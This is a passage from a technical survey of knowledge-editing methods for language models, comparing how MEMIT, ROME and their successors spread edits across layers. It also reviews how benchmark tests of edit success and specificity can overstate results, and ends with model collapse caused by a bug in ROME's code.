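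Spreading the edit may not protect subjects that resemble the edited one. The penalty applies to each layer separately, but the rest of the model receives the sum of the layers' outputs. If another subject's key overlaps with the edited key to the same degree in all six layers, the six small disturbances point in the same direction and add up to the disturbance that a one-layer edit would cause. They cancel only if the overlap differs in sign from layer to layer.

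### MEMIT's loop

MEMIT works upward through the critical layers:

1. For every fact, search for z, the state that the residual stream should have after the last critical layer, L. This happens once, before any weights change.
2. Start at the first critical layer, l. Run the model on every fact and record the key at this layer and the current state h^L.
3. Assign the layer a fraction of what is still missing: r^l = (z − h^L) / (L − l + 1).
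4. Put these keys and residuals into the single-layer formula, Δ = RKᵀ(λC + KKᵀ)⁻¹, and add the result to the layer's W.
5. Move up one layer and repeat from step 2 with the partly edited model, until layer L is done.

The divisor is the number of layers that remain, including the current one, so in GPT-J it falls from 6 to 1. *MetaKE* counts the remaining edited layers directly, which also works if the range has gaps. MEMIT has to run the model again because changing layer 3 alters the keys that reach layers 4 to 8. The new run also measures how much of δ is still missing, so later layers can make up for a shortfall in earlier ones. MEMIT never returns to a layer, so it cannot correct any shortfall that remains after layer L.

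### The arithmetic for GPT-J

We assume for now that every addition reaches layer 8 unchanged. If each layer also delivers everything assigned to it, layer 3 supplies one sixth of the residual and leaves five sixths. Layer 4 supplies one fifth of what remains, which is also one sixth of the original residual. Each later layer, through layer 8, supplies the same amount.

The preservation term usually keeps a layer from delivering its full residual. In the earlier example with two-entry keys and λ = 1, one layer delivered 56% of its residual. If all six layers do the same, the edit proceeds as follows, with all figures given as percentages of the original residual.

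| Layer | Divisor | Assigned | Delivered | Still missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 16.7 | 9.3 | 90.7 |
| 4 | 5 | 18.1 | 10.2 | 80.5 |
| 5 | 4 | 20.1 | 11.3 | 69.2 |
| 6 | 3 | 23.1 | 12.9 | 56.3 |
| 7 | 2 | 28.2 | 15.8 | 40.5 |
| 8 | 1 | 40.5 | 22.7 | 17.8 |

The six layers together deliver about 82% of the original residual, compared with 56% if MEMIT edited only layer 8. This gain depends on remeasuring the residual before each update. If MEMIT assigned every layer a sixth of the original residual, each would deliver 56% of its sixth, and the total would still be 56%. Because of the remeasuring, layer 8 also supplies more than twice as much as layer 3.

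### What arrives in a real model

In practice, the layers in between do react. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Backward Spreading to Forward Replay*, measured the effect while making 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, whose critical layers are 4 to 8. For each layer, they computed the cosine between the addition and the change it caused at layer 8, which is 1 when the two point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

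They also recorded how much of the residual was still missing after each update. When they edited only layer 8, 55% was missing, which means the layer delivered about 45%. The last column of the table repeats the calculation for GPT-J with five layers and 45% delivery, to show how much would be missing if the additions arrived unchanged.

| Layer | Cosine | Still missing, measured | Still missing, calculated |
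|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.34 | 96% | 91% |
| 5 | 0.41 | 91% | 81% |
| 6 | 0.54 | 83% | 69% |
| 7 | 0.72 | 69% | 53% |
| 8 | 1.00 | 36% | 29% |

MEMIT delivered 64% of the residual, which is well above 45% but below the calculated 71%. The first two layers contributed little, and their low cosines explain why. Let c be the cosine, and let a be the length of the change that arrives, as a fraction of the missing distance. The distance that remains is then

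√(1 − 2ac + a²)

With c = 0.34, the smallest possible remaining distance is 94% of the original, which occurs when a is also 0.34. If a is above 0.68, the edit ends up further from its target than it started. This happened when Liu and colleagues assigned the entire missing residual to every layer instead of dividing it among them. The distance grew to 119% of the original after layer 4 but fell to 23% by layer 8.

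*DOW-KE* reports similar losses with AlphaEdit on Llama-3-8B. Each layer produced about half of its assigned change at its own output, and more was lost on the way to layer 8. About a third of the residual was still missing at the end, but this gap shrank as the number of edited layers rose from one to five.

The missing third is not necessarily a problem, because the overall score was highest when the researchers scaled all the updates down to 90% of their normal size. Scaling them up improved efficacy and generalization but reduced specificity.

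### Whether editing more layers helps

Meng and colleagues found in an ablation on GPT-J that editing more of the layers with strong tracing effects raised efficacy, generalization and specificity together. Liu and colleagues repeated part of this comparison on three models, with 2,000 CounterFact edits in one batch. Specificity here is how often the model's top prediction on a prompt about another subject stayed the same after editing.

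| Model | Layers edited | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | last critical layer only | 76.2% | 48.3% | 80.5% |
| Llama-3 8B | all critical layers | 97.4% | 78.7% | 77.5% |
| GPT-J | last critical layer only | 96.6% | 79.1% | 73.4% |
| GPT-J | all critical layers | 99.8% | 91.8% | 75.0% |
| GPT-2 XL | last critical layer only | 74.4% | 58.7% | 68.8% |
| GPT-2 XL | all critical layers | 94.0% | 82.1% | 63.5% |

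Efficacy and generalization rose on every model, but specificity rose only on GPT-J, the model Meng and colleagues had used. On the other two, spreading the edit looks more like strengthening it, which produces more of the intended changes but also more unintended ones. Lowering λ would also strengthen a one-layer edit, so we cannot tell from a comparison at one setting how much of the improvement comes from using several layers.

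*Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026) also reports a benefit from editing several layers. Its editor uses an algorithm to select a layer, and on Llama-3 8B it did better when it also edited the neighboring layers.

### The case against dividing the residual

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Residual Distribution in Locate-then-Edit Model Editing* that the way MEMIT divides the residual makes its edits inaccurate. They support this with a test of individual shares, a mathematical bound and a large set of editing experiments.

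For the test, they added one layer's share to its MLP output, left the other layers unchanged, and measured how much the new object's probability rose. The last critical layer scored close to 1. Every other layer scored below 0.7, and the first scored below 0.1 in Llama-3 8B, GPT-J and GPT-2 XL. When they instead searched for a separate target at each layer, every layer scored close to 1.

The low scores are weak evidence, because MEMIT is designed for the layers' shares to work together. In GPT-J, the first layer's share is a sixth of δ, and the other five layers are supposed to supply the rest. Small effects can also combine in ways that single-layer tests miss. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (2026) took the weight changes that MEMIT had made in five layers and applied them to the original model separately and together. It measured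 one side effect with a dispersion ratio, which is 1 when editing has no effect. The ratio was between 0.97 and 1.03 with any single layer's change and 0.62 with all five.

Li and colleagues also found that the divided targets differ more from the separately computed ones in layers further from L. Liu and colleagues point out that many different states can lead to the same answer, so this difference doesn't prove that the divided targets are wrong. Their own measurements of how additions change direction on the way to layer 8 are better evidence of a problem.

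### The error bound

The mathematical argument compares MEMIT's update Δ with Δ\*, the update that a separately computed residual R\* would give:

‖Δ\* − Δ‖ ≤ (‖R\* − R^L‖ + (L − l)‖R^L‖) ‖Q‖

R^L is the full residual at the last critical layer, and Q is Kᵀ(λC + KKᵀ)⁻¹. Li and colleagues conclude that the error grows with the distance L − l, the batch size and the number of sequential edits. They acknowledge that a growing upper bound does not prove the error itself grows, and their lower bound is close to zero.

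The bound also exaggerates the role of distance. One line earlier in the proof, the factor before ‖R^L‖ is (L − l)/(L − l + 1), which is always less than 1. For layers one to four steps below L, it is 0.50, 0.67, 0.75 and 0.80. The last line replaces it with L − l, which is 1, 2, 3 and 4 for the same layers. Some growth with distance remains, because ‖R\* − R^L‖ was larger in earlier layers when the researchers measured it.

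The claim about sequences doesn't follow from the formula. In sequential editing, the keys of previous edits add another term inside the inverse in Q. If keys were single numbers, Q would be k/(s + k²), where s includes the previous keys, and Q would shrink as s grew. More previous edits should therefore tend to lower the bound, unless they also make the residuals larger.

Finally, the formula that Li and colleagues analyze leaves out MEMIT's step of remeasuring the residual after each layer is edited. It divides the original model's residual by L − l + 1 at every layer. In GPT-J, the assigned shares would then be 1/6, 1/5, 1/4, 1/3, 1/2 and 1, which add up to 2.45 times the residual. MEMIT assigns each layer a fraction of the residual that remains, so its shares add up to exactly 1 if every layer produces its full assigned change. *Hierarchical Orthogonal Residual Spread for Precise Massive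 Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) also omits the remeasuring step when it describes MEMIT. The bound therefore applies to a somewhat different procedure, and the evidence against dividing the residual comes mainly from the editing results.

### Editing only the first and last critical layers

Li and colleagues' alternative, BLUE (Boundary Layer UpdatE), edits only the first and last critical layers. It searches for a separate target at each one and uses that layer's full residual instead of dividing a single residual across layers.

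They first edited the critical layers in order, running a new search at each and stopping it once its loss was below 0.05. On Llama-3 8B, the search took an average of 25 steps at layer 4, 11.1 at layer 5, 0.6 at layer 6, and none at layers 7 and 8. Two updates were usually enough, so they settled on two layers. In a later ablation on the same model, editing layers 4 and 8 worked best.

The researchers added BLUE to four editors: MEMIT, AlphaEdit, PRUNE and RECT. The last two restrain MEMIT's weight changes. They inserted 2,000 facts in successive batches of 100, using CounterFact and zsRE. The table gives the average relative improvement in the scores for each of the 12 combinations of model and editor.

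| Editor | Llama-3 8B | GPT-J | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 129.6% | 6.7% | 17.0% |
| PRUNE | 144.5% | 44.4% | 41.2% |
| RECT | 27.1% | 0.6% | 9.5% |
| AlphaEdit | 2.5% | 0.0% | 4.0% |

The mean of these numbers is the 35.59% that the paper's abstract reports. Two of the 12 account for almost two-thirds of the total, so the mean is far above the median of about 13%. The biggest improvements came where the original editor had performed poorly. On CounterFact, ordinary MEMIT left Llama-3 with 65.7% efficacy and 51.6% specificity, and BLUE raised these to 99.6% and 83.8%. AlphaEdit already performed well on the sequence of edits and gained little.

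BLUE also preserved more of the model's general ability. After 3,000 edits in batches of 100, Llama-3 kept most of its performance on six language tasks with BLUE but lost nearly all of it with ordinary MEMIT.

The results for a single batch of 10,000 CounterFact edits are more mixed. Each overall score in this table is the harmonic mean of the other three columns.

| Model | Method | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity | Overall score |
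|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | MEMIT | 93.5 | 74.1 | 84.2 | 83.2 |
| Llama-3 8B | MEMIT with BLUE | 99.3 | 93.8 | 79.3 | 90.0 |
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 98.7 | 87.1 | 74.1 | 85.5 |
| GPT-J | MEMIT with BLUE | 99.6 | 97.4 | 64.9 | 84.0 |
| GPT-2 XL | MEMIT | 79.6 | 65.9 | 70.0 | 71.4 |
| GPT-2 XL | MEMIT with BLUE | 87.5 | 78.1 | 65.4 | 75.9 |

BLUE improved efficacy and generalization but lowered specificity on all three models. On GPT-J, the loss outweighed the gains. For a single large batch, BLUE seems to make stronger edits but disturb similar subjects somewhat more. For a long sequence of edits, it can improve all three scores, mostly by preventing a collapse. The experiments cannot show that dividing the residual caused the collapse, because BLUE also changes the number of edited layers and adds a second search for a target.

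Even with that second search, BLUE was faster than the original method in nearly every case when Li and colleagues timed 300 edits made one at a time. Likely reasons are that it updates two matrices instead of five or six and that the second search tends to be short. But Liu and colleagues and *DOW-KE* both describe the second search as doubling the work of finding targets, so it may make BLUE slower, especially in large batches, where finding targets takes most of MEMIT's time.

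### Targets that fit together

BLUE runs its two searches independently, so their targets may be incompatible. Liu and colleagues' method, FE, needs only one search, at the first critical layer. It puts that layer's target into the residual stream, runs the model forward, and uses the state after each later critical layer as that layer's target. These targets reflect how the layers in between respond to the change, which MEMIT's division does not account for.

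FE then makes the same least-squares updates as MEMIT, but assigns each layer the full difference from its own target. After each of the five updates to Llama-3, the share of the residual still missing at layer 8 was 37%, 15%, 8%, 5% and 3%. Halving the gap five times would also leave 3%, so updates that close only part of the gap do little harm when every layer moves the state in the right direction. Assigning full residuals in MEMIT's original direction had left 23% missing.

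In the single batch of 2,000 CounterFact edits, FE raised MEMIT's generalization on Llama-3 from 78.7% to 93.0% and its specificity from 77.5% to 82.7%. Both measures also rose on GPT-J and GPT-2 XL. FE doesn't change MEMIT's weight formula, so these results are more direct evidence than BLUE's that better targets can improve an edit without the usual trade-off.

However, FE largely abandons small, evenly spread changes to the matrices. The first layer alone closes 63% of the gap, and Liu and colleagues name this concentration as a limitation. FE's advantage over ordinary MEMIT was also less consistent when *DOW-KE* tested 2,000 CounterFact edits in 20 batches. FE's overall score was far higher on Llama-3 (85.0 to 59.9), about the same on GPT-2 XL (78.0 to 77.4) and lower on GPT-J (80.7 to 82.6). AlphaEdit with BLUE scored above 89 on all three models.

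*DOW-KE*'s own method optimizes the updates to all the critical layers together, without assigning shares or targets to layers. An update such as MEMIT's is the product of R, which determines what the layer adds, and Q, which determines which keys trigger the addition. The method fixes Q in advance and finds R for all these layers at once by gradient descent, based on the fully edited model's answer. The search can therefore correct for losses between layers. In an ablation on Llama-3, this raised generalization from 90.1% to 95.6% at almost the same specificity (77.9% compared with 77.6%).

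*Hierarchical Orthogonal Residual Spread* keeps separate residuals but makes those of adjacent layers orthogonal (at right angles) so that the layers' edits do not duplicate each other. It also uses a trained network to help produce the residuals, so its overall results do not isolate the effect of the orthogonal spread.

### Editing low and high layers together

All these methods edit the layers where the model appears to look up its old answer. Shi, Chen and colleagues argue in *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024) that an editor should instead look for places where the model treats the old and new answers differently. They ran 10,000 prompts through LLaMA 7B, used the model's final output matrix to read a prediction from every layer's state, and followed the rank of both answers from layer to layer.

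In the low layers, at the subject's last token, the old answer rose sharply in rank while the new one rose only slightly. In the middle layers, at the end of the prompt, both rose. They diverged again in the early high layers, where the old answer became more probable and the new one fell in rank. Shi and colleagues concluded that an edit should change both the low and the high layers but need not change the middle ones.

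The editor JEEP searches for two additions together, one for the subject's last token in the low layers and one for the prompt's last token in the high layers. The search uses a single loss for both, so it can adjust each to the other. JEEP then uses MEMIT's formula to update the low MLPs first and then the high ones. The keys for the high layers come from the end of the full prompt, so unlike MEMIT's keys, they can reflect the relation as well as the subject.

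JEEP also uses a rule from PMET to split the residual among the low layers. The rule divides by √(L − l + 1) instead of L − l + 1, which gives the earlier layers a larger share. In the GPT-J example with 56% delivery, this rule would deliver 93% of the residual instead of 82%, with 23% coming from the first layer and 10% from the last.

After 10,000 CounterFact edits on GPT-J, JEEP's overall score was 86.5, compared with 86.2 for PMET and 85.8 for MEMIT. On LLaMA 7B, JEEP scored 85.9, PMET 84.8 and MEMIT 84.1.

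| Version | Overall score |
|---|---|
| JEEP | 85.9 |
| Equal division in the low layers | 85.4 |
| Low layers only | 84.1 |
| Low and high layers, with separate searches | 83.3 |
| High layers only | 66.3 |

Most of the edit's effect comes from changing the low layers. Changing the high layers as well helps only if a single search covers both regions. When each region had its own search, editing both scored lower than editing the low layers alone.

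## Test results from one edit to ten thousand

The original papers tested ROME mostly on one edit at a time and MEMIT on up to 10,000 at once. By the papers' own measures, both methods did far better than the alternatives available in 2022. Later tests showed that these measures overstate how often an edited model gives the new answer and miss much of the change in its other answers.

### Single edits

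Meng and colleagues tested ROME on GPT-2 XL with 7,500 CounterFact records. They compared it with fine-tuning one layer, fine-tuning with a limit on how much each weight can change, and MEND, the trained editing network.

| Method | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (unedited model) | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 | 30.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 | 65.1 |
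| Fine-tuning with a limit | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 | 66.9 |
| MEND | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 | 57.9 |
| MEND, trained on CounterFact | 100.0 | 97.0 | 5.5 | 14.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 | 89.2 |

Every method made the model prefer the new object on the exact prompt used for the edit. Ordinary fine-tuning also worked on most rephrasings, but it made the model prefer the new object on about 60% of the prompts about similar subjects. Limiting how much the weights could change prevented most of that spillover, but the edit then failed on half of the rephrasings. MEND had both problems. Training it on CounterFact fixed the failures on rephrasings, but the model then preferred the new object for nearly all the similar subjects too.

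ROME lost only 2.7 points of specificity. On GPT-J, with 2,000 records, it scored 91.5 overall, and specificity fell from 83.0% before editing to 78.9%. It scored 87.4 and 88.2 overall on two smaller versions of GPT-2.

ROME succeeded on the edited fact by wide margins. The new object's probability exceeded the old one's by an average of 97.9 percentage points on the edit prompt and 62.7 on rephrasings. On prompts about similar subjects, the correct object led by an average of only 4.2 points, but it had led by only 5.0 before the edit. The unedited model evidently gave the correct object little probability on many of these prompts, so the specificity test often compares two unlikely answers.

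The researchers also asked 15 volunteers to judge text from GPT-2 XL after 50 edits. For each edit, the volunteers ranked three passages, one each from the unedited model, the ROME-edited model and a model fine-tuned with the limit. They rated ROME's text more consistent with the new fact 1.8 times as often as the fine-tuned model's, but rated the fine-tuned model's text more fluent 1.3 times as often as ROME's. The automatic fluency scores, which measure repetition, did not reflect this difference in fluency (621.9 for ROME and 621.4 for fine-tuning).

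One edit made Shanghai the twin city of Tirana, the capital of Albania. Given the start of a sentence about the language spoken in Tirana's twin city, the ROME-edited model wrote loosely connected sentences about the Chinese economy, while the fine-tuned model wrote more smoothly but about Albanians. All three raters judged ROME's passage the most consistent and the fine-tuned model's the most fluent.

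### From one edit to ten thousand

Meng and colleagues tested MEMIT by editing GPT-J with sets of CounterFact facts in 17 sizes, from 1 to 10,000 facts. They first removed edits that gave the same subject and relation two different objects.

ROME worked well up to 10 edits and started to degrade at 32. MEND began to decline at 6 edits and had lost all efficacy before 1,000. The next table shows the results after 10,000 edits.

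| Method | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity | Overall score | Fluency | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (unedited model) | 15.2 | 17.7 | 83.5 | 22.4 | 622.4 | 29.4 |
| Fine-tuning | 99.4 | 77.0 | 46.9 | 67.6 | 293.9 | 15.9 |
| MEND | 15.7 | 18.5 | 83.0 | 23.1 | 618.4 | 31.1 |
| ROME, in sequence | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 | 50.3 | 589.6 | 3.3 |
| MEMIT | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 | 85.8 | 619.9 | 40.1 |

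MEMIT had by far the best results, but the model's failure rate on specificity prompts rose from 16.5% to 26.3%. MEND's specificity stayed high because it left the model almost unchanged.

The other two rows show that a single score can mislead. Fine-tuning had the highest efficacy, but the model's text became so repetitive that its fluency score fell by more than half. ROME's three scores of about 50% are what choosing randomly between the two objects would produce. Its fluency score still looks fairly normal because the measure penalizes only repetition, so varied nonsense can score well. Its consistency score of 3.3 shows that the text shared almost no vocabulary with the reference articles.

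On the larger GPT-NeoX, MEMIT scored 82.0 overall after 10,000 edits, with 97.2% efficacy, 82.2% generalization and 70.8% specificity. The unedited model's specificity was 81.6%.

Meng and colleagues also used MEMIT to insert 10,000 true facts from zsRE into GPT-J. Efficacy was 96.7%, generalization was 89.7%, and specificity barely changed, from 27.0% to 26.6%. The specificity test rarely detects spillover, but it can detect a complete breakdown, since the score fell to 0.9% after 10,000 ROME edits.

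### Harder facts, true facts and running times

Some relations are harder to edit than others. Meng and colleagues made 300 edits for each of 27 relations, and every method had trouble changing the sport that an athlete plays. For this relation, and for the company that owns a product, MEMIT showed a trade-off between generalization and specificity. In batches of up to 700 facts that mixed two relations, the scores stayed close to the average of the scores from editing each relation separately.

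Two demonstrations came closer to practical use. After the November 2022 US elections, the researchers inserted the winners into GPT-J, with 100% efficacy and 94% generalization. They also inserted the constellations of 289 stars, which raised GPT-J's accuracy in naming them from 53% to 86%.

MEMIT and ROME were slow compared with the alternatives. On GPT-J, 10,000 edits took:

| Method | Time |
|---|---|
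| MEND | 98 seconds |
| Fine-tuning | 29 minutes |
| MEMIT | 7.4 hours |
| ROME | 12.3 hours |

MEND's time excludes training its editing network, and MEMIT's excludes computing C. Running MEMIT's target searches in parallel would shorten its time, but ROME has to finish each edit before starting the next.

### Preferring an answer and giving it

CounterFact's main scores show whether the new object is more probable than the old one, not whether the model would generate the new object. To measure the difference, Pohl, Ploner and Akbik (2025), in *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors*, edited GPT-J with 2,048 CounterFact records in batches of 16 and scored the results in three ways. They made the usual comparison of probabilities, counted how many of the expected answer's tokens the model ranked first, and checked whether the expected answer appeared in the next 20 tokens the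 model generated.

| Editor | Comparison of two objects | Tokens ranked first | Answer in generated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (unedited model) | 61.4% | 9.5% | 20.0% |
| MEMIT | 86.6% | 31.2% | 46.2% |
| LoRA, a cheaper form of fine-tuning | 68.8% | 35.6% | 44.2% |
| New facts placed in the prompt | 79.4% | 39.1% | 51.1% |

MEMIT scored best on the usual measure, but stating the new facts in the prompt scored better on the other two. These scores appear to combine prompts about the edited facts with prompts about other subjects, because an unedited GPT-J would score far below 61.4% on the edited facts alone. The table therefore can't show how often the edits failed, but it shows that the choice of test can change which editor scores best.

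Searching generated text for the expected answer can also produce errors, because the answer may appear in an unrelated statement. For the prompt "Alcide De Gasperi worked in", the expected answer was Rome. The model wrote about De Gasperi's career in the Italian Parliament and later gave Rome as his birthplace, so the test counted the output as correct. Pohl and colleagues checked 200 examples by hand and found that longer outputs produced more of these false matches.

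### When the test supplies part of the answer

Teacher forcing, a common way to score answers with several tokens, gives the model the correct preceding tokens before it predicts each one. Suppose the answer is "Massachusetts Institute of Technology", with one token per word, and the edited model would begin with "Illinois". The test marks the first token wrong, then supplies "Massachusetts". The model can easily predict "Institute", "of" and "Technology" from there, so it scores 75%, although it would not have written the correct answer on its own.

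In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) built QAEdit, a dataset of 19,249 questions from three existing question-answering datasets, and used edits to correct a model's wrong answers. They also tested edits on CounterFact and zsRE. Each edit started from the original model. They used R-ROME, a corrected version of ROME.

The researchers scored every edit with two tests. In the older test, they gave the model only the question, supplied the correct tokens, and counted how many the model predicted. In the freer test, they gave the model a short instruction with the question and let it write until it reached a stopping point, then another language model judged the answer. The table shows how often edits succeeded on their own prompts.

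| Model | Method | CounterFact, supplied tokens | CounterFact, free answer | QAEdit, supplied tokens | QAEdit, free answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | ROME | 99.6% | 83.6% | 95.5% | 58.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | MEMIT | 99.7% | 79.7% | 92.9% | 55.2% |
| Mistral 7B | ROME | 96.5% | 86.6% | 84.5% | 55.5% |
| Mistral 7B | MEMIT | 96.2% | 88.7% | 85.0% | 56.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | ROME | 99.9% | 87.7% | 98.7% | 69.1% |
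| Llama 3 8B | MEMIT | 99.8% | 88.2% | 96.7% | 64.9% |

The paper's headline success rate of 38.5%, instead of about 96%, is an average over six methods on Llama 2, including one that succeeded only 1.2% of the time. It is lower than any result for ROME or MEMIT, which kept most of their success on CounterFact but lost about 30 to 40 percentage points on QAEdit.

Llama 3's generalization score on rephrased CounterFact prompts rose from 42.2% to 49.1% with ROME and from 51.6% to 55.7% with MEMIT when the model answered freely. But all four scores are far below those in the original papers, which used a test that the model passed if it gave the new object a higher probability than the old one.

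Yang and colleagues tested Llama 3 on 3,000 QAEdit questions, changing one part of the test at a time to find out where the losses came from. Each row below keeps the changes from the rows above it.

| Change to the test | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|
| None (question only, supplied tokens) | 98.5% | 96.5% |
| Add a short instruction to the prompt | 93.0% | 90.7% |
| Let the model write its own tokens | 85.1% | 78.6% |
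| Judge the answer as a whole | 78.3% | 70.4% |
| Let the model continue past the correct answer's length | 55.6% | 52.9% |

The last change caused the largest drop. Edited models often gave the right answer and then kept writing. When asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, one wrote Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen's name over and over. Another correctly answered "April 1st" to a question about April Fools' Day, then added that the day ends at noon on April 2nd. Under the judge's instructions, both repetition and contradiction count as errors.

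These faults matter to anyone using the model, but they differ from failing to learn the fact. The search for a target rewards only the new object, so it does nothing to make the model stop afterward. The scores just before the last change, 78.3% and 70.4%, are probably closer to how often the edited model begins with the right answer. A fuller comparison would also show how often unedited models ramble after answering a question correctly.

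The final scores in this breakdown are also about 12 to 14 points below the Llama 3 results in the previous table. That difference is too large to come from sampling 3,000 questions at random. A different rule for when the model should stop might explain the difference.

### Later tests of free answers

Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, accept the criticism of supplied tokens but object to the judge. Most expected answers are shorter than five tokens, while the judge may have to read as many as 512, and they argue that this difference biases its decisions. They also think a correct written answer is not enough to show that an edit has replaced the old fact.

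Their alternative is a multiple-choice question that offers the old answer, the new answer and, in one version, an option to express uncertainty. They tested three newer editors on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, but not ROME or MEMIT. AlphaEdit, the closest relative of MEMIT among them, scored 96.2% with supplied tokens, 78.0% when the model had to write the exact answer, and 84.4% with a judge. The unedited model scored 45.7% with supplied tokens but only 18.1% when it had to write the answer.

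Edited models chose the new answer in the multiple-choice test much less often than their efficacy scores would suggest. Gu and colleagues conclude that the old knowledge is still in the model. But Park and colleagues found that MEMIT edits often failed after a sentence containing the old object, so listing the old answer in the question may instead cause the model to revert to it.

The older way of testing is still in use. In their 2026 comparison of layers, Datta and colleagues scored edits with supplied tokens instead of letting the model write its own, so their near-perfect efficacy figures have the weakness Yang and colleagues described. *HoReN* (2026) lets the model write its own tokens but cuts the output to the length of the expected answer, which hides any rambling.

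Jung, Son and Lim (2026), in *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization*, scored R-ROME and MEMIT with supplied tokens and with free answers on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They made the edits one by one and tested the models only at the end, when both methods had mostly failed. After the zsRE edits, R-ROME on Qwen2.5 scored 22.6% with supplied tokens but only 5.4% with free answers. MEMIT scored below 5% on both tests for both models and datasets, so the choice of test made little difference to its results.

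### Specificity scores that hardly move

The usual specificity scores have a similar weakness. In *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) checked whether these scores respond to λ, the preservation weight. They made 2,000 MEMIT edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct in one batch and varied λ from 150 to 1.5 million. They also measured how often the model's top next-token prediction stayed the same on prompts that the edits should not affect.

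| λ | CounterFact specificity | CounterFact, same top prediction | zsRE specificity | zsRE, same top prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 89.3% | 100% | 38.5% | 100% |
| 1,500,000 | 89.7% | 95.4% | 39.4% | 82.6% |
| 150,000 | 89.2% | 86.5% | 42.2% | 56.0% |
| 15,000 (the usual value) | 87.7% | 76.8% | 43.4% | 43.6% |
| 1,500 | 87.2% | 74.3% | 43.1% | 38.4% |
| 150 | 87.1% | 74.1% | 42.9% | 29.4% |

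At the usual λ, specificity on CounterFact was only 1.6 points below the unedited model's, although the top prediction had changed on almost a quarter of the prompts. On zsRE, the top prediction had changed on more than half of the prompts, but the specificity score went up. Anyone who tuned λ using these scores would conclude that weak protection does almost no harm.

The zsRE score uses supplied tokens, and much of it doesn't reflect what the model knows. Liu and colleagues used a language model to judge the unedited Llama 3's answers to 2,000 of the dataset's specificity questions. Llama 3 answered only about a third correctly. Its token score was 40.6% on those questions and 37.6% on the ones it got wrong.

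The new measure detects changes in the top prediction, though, and some of these may be harmless. An instruction-tuned model might begin its answer with "The" before the edits and with the name afterwards. That may be why the zsRE score rose, since the edits train the model to give short answers like those in the dataset.

None of the original scores tests mathematics, coding or reasoning. *Moir* reports such tests alongside edit scores, and shows that similar or better edit scores can accompany worse results on the other tests. After a single batch of 1,000 MEMIT edits to OLMo-2, the harmonic mean of five edit measures was almost the same with C from Wikipedia (50.9%) as with C from the model's own text (51.0%), but the GSM8K score was 64.2% with Wikipedia and 69.7% with the model's own text. After 2,000 edits to Qwen3-8B, Wikipedia gave the better edit score (51.7% compared with 49.6%)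 but the worse GSM8K score (78.7% compared with 84.7%).

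## Model damage from single edits and from long sequences of edits

A single edit with the original ROME code can sometimes wreck a model because of an error that researchers found and fixed in 2024. Long sequences of edits cause a different kind of damage, which builds up with each edit and also affects MEMIT and the corrected version of ROME.

### Collapse after one edit

In *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) used ROME to make each CounterFact edit on a fresh copy of the original model. They checked for damage with perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average −log P, where P is the probability the model gives to each actual token in the text. A model that always divided its probability evenly among 50 tokens, including the correct one, would have a perplexity of 50.

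A perplexity above 1,000 counted as a collapse. This happened after 77 of the 21,919 edits to GPT-2 XL, 85 to GPT-J and 21 to Llama 2 7B. The table shows the worst edit for each model, with scores before and after. PIQA tests whether a model can pick which of two ways to do an everyday task would work, and LAMBADA tests whether it can predict the last word of a passage. Guessing scores 50% on PIQA, 25% on HellaSwag and 0% on LAMBADA.

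| Model | Perplexity | PIQA | HellaSwag | LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 68 → 179,838 | 70.8% → 52.7% | 40.0% → 25.7% | 44.6% → 0% |
| GPT-J | 50 → 184,391 | 75.4% → 51.9% | 49.5% → 26.2% | 61.4% → 0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 37 → 7,751 | 78.5% → 50.9% | 57.1% → 26.1% | 68.1% → 0.1% |

GPT-2 XL has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so giving every token the same probability would give a perplexity of about 50,000. The edited model's perplexity was much higher.

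The usual editing scores can miss such a collapse. One edit to GPT-2 XL, which made Microsoft the manufacturer of Motion, an Apple product, raised the perplexity to 6,275 and lowered the PIQA score to 54.6%. The model still passed the specificity check and had a normal fluency score of 612. Another edit, which moved Vanderbilt University to Toronto, failed the specificity check but left the perplexity at 68. Averages over thousands of edits also hide a failure that affects fewer than one edit in 200.

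The edits that collapsed the models changed ordinary facts. One changed the creator of Minecraft to IBM, and another made Canada a part of FIFA instead of NATO. In GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, nearly all the subjects of these edits were single common words at the start of the prompt.

### Two versions of the key in one formula

Two groups independently traced the collapse to ROME's code: Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, and Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing*. ROME's published formula is

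Δ = (z − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

where k is the subject's key averaged over random prefixes. The code uses this prefixed key in some places, but in others it uses the bare key k°, which comes from the prompt without a prefix:

Δ = (z − Wk°)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k°)

The published denominator combines k with itself, so it is always positive. The denominator in the code combines two different vectors and can be close to zero, which makes the update very large. The edit still works on its own prompt because multiplying Δ by k° cancels the denominator and leaves z − Wk°, but the denominator does not cancel for other keys.

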